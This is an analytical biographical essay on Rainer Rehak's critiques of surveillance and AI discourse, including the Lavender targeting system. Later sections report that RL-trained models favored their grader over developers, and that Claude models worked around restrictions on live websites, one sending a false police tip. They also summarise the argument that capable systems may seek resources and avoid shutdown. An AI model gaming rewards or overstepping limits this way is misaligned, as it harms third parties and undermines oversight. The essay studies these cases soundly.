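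Supporters of face searches point to Daniela Klette, whom police had sought for three decades as a member of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group. A journalist found pictures of her online with a commercial face search engine, months before police arrested her in Berlin in February 2024. Supporters argue that the police should be able to use a tool that is open to everyone else. Rehak worries that the same tool would make it harder for everyone to move freely in public, including online. In October 2024 the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, blocked the new police powers, partly because some states thought they did not go far enough. The next coalition included similar plans in its 2025 coalition agreement.

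"Chat control" is the critics' name for a regulation the European Commission proposed in May 2022 to combat child sexual abuse. It would have allowed authorities to order messengers such as WhatsApp or Signal to search messages for abuse material. Rehak objects that this breaks end-to-end encryption, that detection produces errors, and that offenders do not mainly use messengers for these crimes.

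The Commission and many child protection groups argue that voluntary searches depend on each company's goodwill, and that victims suffer again each time someone shares the images. They add that a phone could check a picture before encrypting it and leave the encryption intact. That is technically correct, but end-to-end encryption is meant to let only the sender and recipient learn what a message contains, and a phone that reports its owner's pictures defeats that purpose.

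Software can recognise copies of known images quite reliably but is less reliable with new ones. If a messaging service carried a billion pictures a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would produce 10,000 false reports daily. Rehak's claim about where offenders operate is less convincing, because the federal criminal police receive around 200,000 tips a year, mostly from platforms that already search voluntarily. But about half of these tips concern nothing illegal in Germany, which supports his point about errors.

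In November 2025 EU member states agreed on a negotiating position that dropped compulsory scanning but would let companies keep scanning voluntarily. The European Parliament had already voted in 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages.

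## Writings on AI, 2021 to 2026

Several of the plans Rehak opposed in these campaigns relied on software to recognise faces or detect abuse in pictures. Since 2021 he has also written about what people expect of AI, first about the words they use for it and later about the beliefs those words encourage.

### How technical words reach politics

Computer scientists say that a program "learns", "recognises" or "decides". In *The Language Labyrinth*, Rehak (2021) sees no harm in this among specialists, who know the narrow technical meanings. But the words spread through company blogs and news reports to politicians' briefings, where readers know only the everyday meanings. Someone who believes that a program understands cases may then let it judge benefit claims.

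He illustrates the difference between the two meanings with artificial neural networks, the technique behind most current AI. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal if the sum exceeds a threshold. The neurons form layers, and each layer feeds the next. In image recognition, the first layer receives the colours of the pixels and the last gives a probability for each kind of object. To "train" the network, engineers run many labelled pictures through it and adjust the weights slightly each time until the results are good enough. Rehak describes the product as a simple program with a very complex configuration file. Unlike a child who is learning, a configuration file has no motives or teachers and cannot get bored.

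He also wrote that such networks have hundreds or thousands of neurons, compared with some 100 billion in the brain. His figure for the networks was out of date by 2021, since OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion adjustable weights, but his point about words does not depend on size.

His main example is a 2018 crash in California, in which a Tesla drove into a parked police car after its driver had switched on the "autopilot" and stopped watching the road. The feature combined driver aids such as lane keeping and speed control. Rehak argues that very few drivers would have expected the car to drive itself if Tesla had called the feature "assisted driving". He offers no evidence of what drivers believed, but California's motor vehicle authority reached a similar view in December 2025, ruling that Tesla's use of the name was deceptive.

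Rehak proposes replacing "decision" with "calculation", "recognition" with "detection", "learning" with "changing the configuration" and "intelligent" with "automated". He would drop "agency" and "autonomy" altogether. He knows that computer scientists will not give up their established terms, so he asks for care mainly when they speak to outsiders, for instance at parliamentary hearings.

The plainer words have a drawback too, because they are so broad. Everything a computer does is calculation, and even a washing machine is automated. A member of parliament who hears only that a system "calculates" doesn't learn whether it does its job well, and may underestimate it.

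In Rehak's account, some people use the misleading words because they believe them and others because they profit from them. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that people can keep using such words despite criticism because they benefit from the everyday meaning and retreat to the technical one when challenged, a practice they call "glosslighting". They cite a well-known paper on making language models write out intermediate steps. Its text left open whether the network was actually "reasoning", but its title stated that the method elicits reasoning.

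### Zeitgeist AI, agency and knowledge

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Rehak shifted his focus from single words used to describe AI to broader beliefs about it. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) challenges about a dozen of these beliefs. He presented the paper in June 2025 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. FIfF-Kommunikation reprinted it that September in an issue with a ChatGPT-generated cover.

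Rehak uses the term "Zeitgeist AI" for the habit of calling almost any digital technology AI, even restaurant booking systems. He quotes a 2022 German report on public administration, which found that many projects described as AI used conventional software. People who argue about "AI" in this sense may be talking about quite different things.

Rehak makes the usual distinction between narrow AI, which engineers build for a specific task area, and general AI. He counts every existing system as narrow, including language models. General AI, as he describes it, would also have motivation, consciousness and emotions. By this definition, a program that could solve any intellectual problem would still be narrow if it felt nothing. He writes that there is no reliable evidence that present computers could ever support general AI, citing a news report about a dispute over a theory of consciousness.

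Rehak similarly argues that AI systems cannot act. In his sense, acting requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a real alternative, a moment of conscious decision and responsibility. He argues that AI systems have none of these because people set their goals from outside, and that ChatGPT's answers vary only because its developers built in random numbers. If a system fails to serve its purpose, the operator adjusts it, as one would any tool. In his view, talk of machines that decide therefore diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build, buy and use them. For the same reason, he holds that a chatbot cannot lie and that anyone misled by one should complain to its operator.

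Rehak also denies that language models process knowledge. A model calculates a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the step. It reproduces the formal relationships between words in the texts it was trained on, while the meaning of those words "technically cannot matter to the system". In his view, this is why the style is usually impeccable and the content sometimes invented. He concludes that truth is not a relevant criterion for the output and cannot easily become one. He calls "general purpose" a misleading marketing term, because a model will respond to any request, but only someone who knows the subject can tell whether the response is useful.

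### Who chooses the goal?

The best argument in the paper concerns optimisation and does not depend on how clever AI is. A factory can use AI to detect unusual vibrations in a machine and repair it before it breaks. Hardly anyone objects to the goal or the method. A school that wants pupils to learn more also has an agreed goal, but people will disagree about the method if software tracks pupils' behaviour and friendships. A government that wants AI to make "better" political decisions has not named a goal. Someone has to define what counts as an improvement before software can optimise anything, and in politics people disagree about that definition. Rehak therefore calls it circular to expect "apolitical" solutions from AI.

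A system's technical details can hide its designers' choice of priorities. Police in several countries have used software that predicts where crimes will happen based on the locations and types of past ones. Rehak points out that the software would send officers to the financial district if its designers also counted the value of the damage. He makes the same point about city planning. If an AI system calculated that a car-free city was best, people would immediately argue about the priorities its designers had built in, and they would be no closer to agreement than before.

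A defender of AI in government could reply that a good model might show which goals conflict and suggest new compromises. Rehak allows for some of this, since he accepts that AI can calculate scenarios, but somebody still has to choose between them.

Rehak concludes that people should not expect a powerful, good AI to save them or an uncontrollable superintelligence to wipe them out. He wants public debate to deal with existing harms, including worse-paid work, exploitation in the global supply chain for data, surveillance, fraud, rising energy use, military AI, the growing power of a few companies and careless automation in the welfare state.

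Rehak dismisses warnings of extinction by AI without examining the technical arguments for them. He cites two appeals from 2023, one for a pause in large AI experiments and one that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but only as examples of a dystopian narrative. A common argument behind such warnings is that a capable system would do better at almost any goal if it acquired resources and avoided being shut down, so training could produce both behaviors without anyone intending them. This argument does not depend on the system being conscious, so Rehak's denial that AI has agency does not rebut it.

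### Lavender

Rehak's most detailed example of misplaced agency is Lavender, software that the Israeli military uses to process intelligence about people in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in the magazine +972 in April 2024, relying on unnamed intelligence officers, whose accounts Fortune (2024) could not verify. The officers said that Lavender scored people by how closely they resembled known militants. They also said, according to the Lieber Institute at the US military academy West Point, that it recommended at least 37,000 targets in the first six weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

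Rehak represented FIfF in a joint statement with other peace groups, which Berliner Gazette published in English as *The Myth of 'Targeted Killing'*. The statement repeats reports that a manual check of several hundred names found Lavender right about 90 percent of the time. If the same error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The army reportedly tolerated five to 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking target, and more than 100 for some senior commanders.

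He has since returned to the case in lectures and in a FAccT paper with Taylor Kate Woodcock, a scholar of international law. In his June 2026 talk at the Bits & Bäume summit, *AI as moral red herring in warfare*, Rehak (2026) called the idea of "AI-enabled targeted killing" completely misleading and said it concealed the actual goal, which was to harm civilians.

He had explained the reasoning in a lecture the month before, according to *Bericht* (2026), a report by the host, Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz. Lavender gives each person a score. People decide what score makes someone a target, how many civilian deaths they will accept and what kind of bomb to use. A second program estimates when the target is in a certain place, often at home with the family. An officer must approve the strike, but often has only about 20 seconds to decide. On days when the system found no enemies, someone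 reportedly lowered the threshold so that the strikes could continue.

Rehak puts the responsibility on the politicians, military leaders and companies that set these values. He thinks the debate over whether a "black box" or a human decided distracts from their responsibility. He also doesn't accept errors as regrettable exceptions, because anyone who puts thousands of names through a system with a known error rate has accepted those errors in advance. He compares the whole arrangement to a "dumb bomb" and considers its use a war crime.

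The military rejects this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence and does not select targets. The IDF says an analyst must identify each target independently, a second officer must approve it, and a commander decides on the strike after assessing the expected civilian harm in that case. In an earlier reply to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

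Both sides insist that Lavender is a tool and that people decide. Even the campaign Stop Killer Robots classes it as data processing, not an autonomous weapon. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) reports that Israel uses this point in its defence and has likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet. The agency argument can therefore show who must answer for the strikes, but not what those people did, including how long officers looked at each name and whether anyone moved the threshold. The military's statement mostly sets out its rules, while the officers describe what happened in practice, so the safeguards it lists do not refute their accounts.

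Rehak's claim about the goal is harder to support. According to the joint statement, the army supposedly bombed people at home because they were easier to find there, which suggests indifference to their families more than a wish to kill them. He does not need the stronger claim, since the law of war also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive. The statement also describes such systems as "not simply tools", because they have a built-in purpose. This fits poorly with his 2025 paper, although that purpose still comes from the people who built the system.

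### The proofs of autumn 2026

Rehak's latest known statements on AI are his lectures of May and June 2026, which predate the results that bear most directly on his technical claims. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song used GPT-6.2 Astra, a publicly available general model, to solve a decades-old problem about the cheapest way to connect a network. Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

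In 2025 Rehak thought language models might be useful for entertainment, artistic inspiration, help with programming and mass-producing spam, a list that is now far too short. His category of narrow AI has also lost most of its meaning, because it groups a chess program with a model that can solve research problems in mathematics and write software. But he was right that somebody has to judge the output. Lean can do this in mathematics, but there is no such checker for a legal opinion or a plan for a school. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

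His claim about knowledge has held up less well. The models' training text contained no proof of the conjecture, so "statistically recombined" is at best a very incomplete description of what they did. Accuracy had also become a criterion by the time his paper appeared, because AI companies were training models with rewards for correct answers in mathematics and for code that passed tests.

Rehak could fairly defend his philosophical point by replying that a proof is itself a matter of form and that Lean understands nothing either. But he used the point to explain what language models cannot do, and if manipulating form is enough to settle a 35-year-old conjecture, the point can no longer be used to identify their limits.

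### Intentions that nobody set

The claim that people set an AI system's intentions from outside faces a different difficulty. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scores well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions more often did what the grader favored.

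Rehak would point out that people chose the grader and the training. But nobody asked for a model that puts its grader's wishes above its developers'. Developers set a reward, and the model may learn something from it other than what they wanted.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders.

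Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for its internal evaluations, much as Rehak expects the maker of a tool to do. He would probably class the incidents as errors, since he writes that results follow from design decisions, "including random factors or errors". But with that addition, the claim fits anything a system might do, so it doesn't help anyone decide what precautions to take. A program that gets around a barrier needs different precautions from one that crashes.

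*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful term, "agentic tool", for something that pursues goals people have given it and acts with some independence, but need not have human-like intentions or bear moral responsibility. This term keeps what Rehak most wants to protect. He would have to give up his demand to drop the word "agency", because it is hard to describe what happened on those websites without some such word.

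Both findings weaken the claim that AI systems have only the goals people give them, which is the closest thing to a reason Rehak's paper has for dismissing the danger of human extinction. Neither finding shows that AI is likely to cause extinction.

### Does responsibility depend on what AI can do?

Rehak's point about responsibility does not depend on these technical claims. He writes that AI raises questions not fundamentally different from those that arose when organisations began to use cement, differential equations or sniffer dogs. The dog may be a better example than he intended, because the police answer for it if it bites a bystander, even though it has wishes of its own and nobody programmed it. Employers also often have to answer for their employees, who have agency in every sense that Rehak lists.

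Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024) argues that a state remains responsible for violations of the law of war when it uses automated or semi-automated systems such as Lavender. After a strike on an Iranian elementary school killed at least 175 people, some observers speculated that Anthropic's Claude was partly to blame. An article in Lawfare replied that the problem was the US Defense Department's flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was involved. The Philadelphia police directed their anger at Anthropic, which had taken two months to detect and report a false tip.

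An AI system's capability still affects how people should divide the responsibility. If a hospital buys a system that gets around its own restrictions, the hospital may have had no way to foresee this, and more of the blame belongs to the developer. If the hospital had read about such behaviour and connected the system to its patient records anyway, more of the blame belongs to the hospital. A theory that treats every AI system as an ordinary tool makes it hard to tell these cases apart.

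Kapoor and colleagues share much of Rehak's political outlook but not his technical claims. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society, and call for institutional reform and more resilience against AI's risks.

Rehak's own warnings would be stronger if he made the same concession, because many of the harms he lists grow as the systems become more capable. In a May 2026 lecture, he noted that the Israeli military had experimented with using language models to monitor telephone calls, but that such models were still considered too error-prone for the task. If they become reliable, an agency will no longer need an officer to monitor each line it taps.
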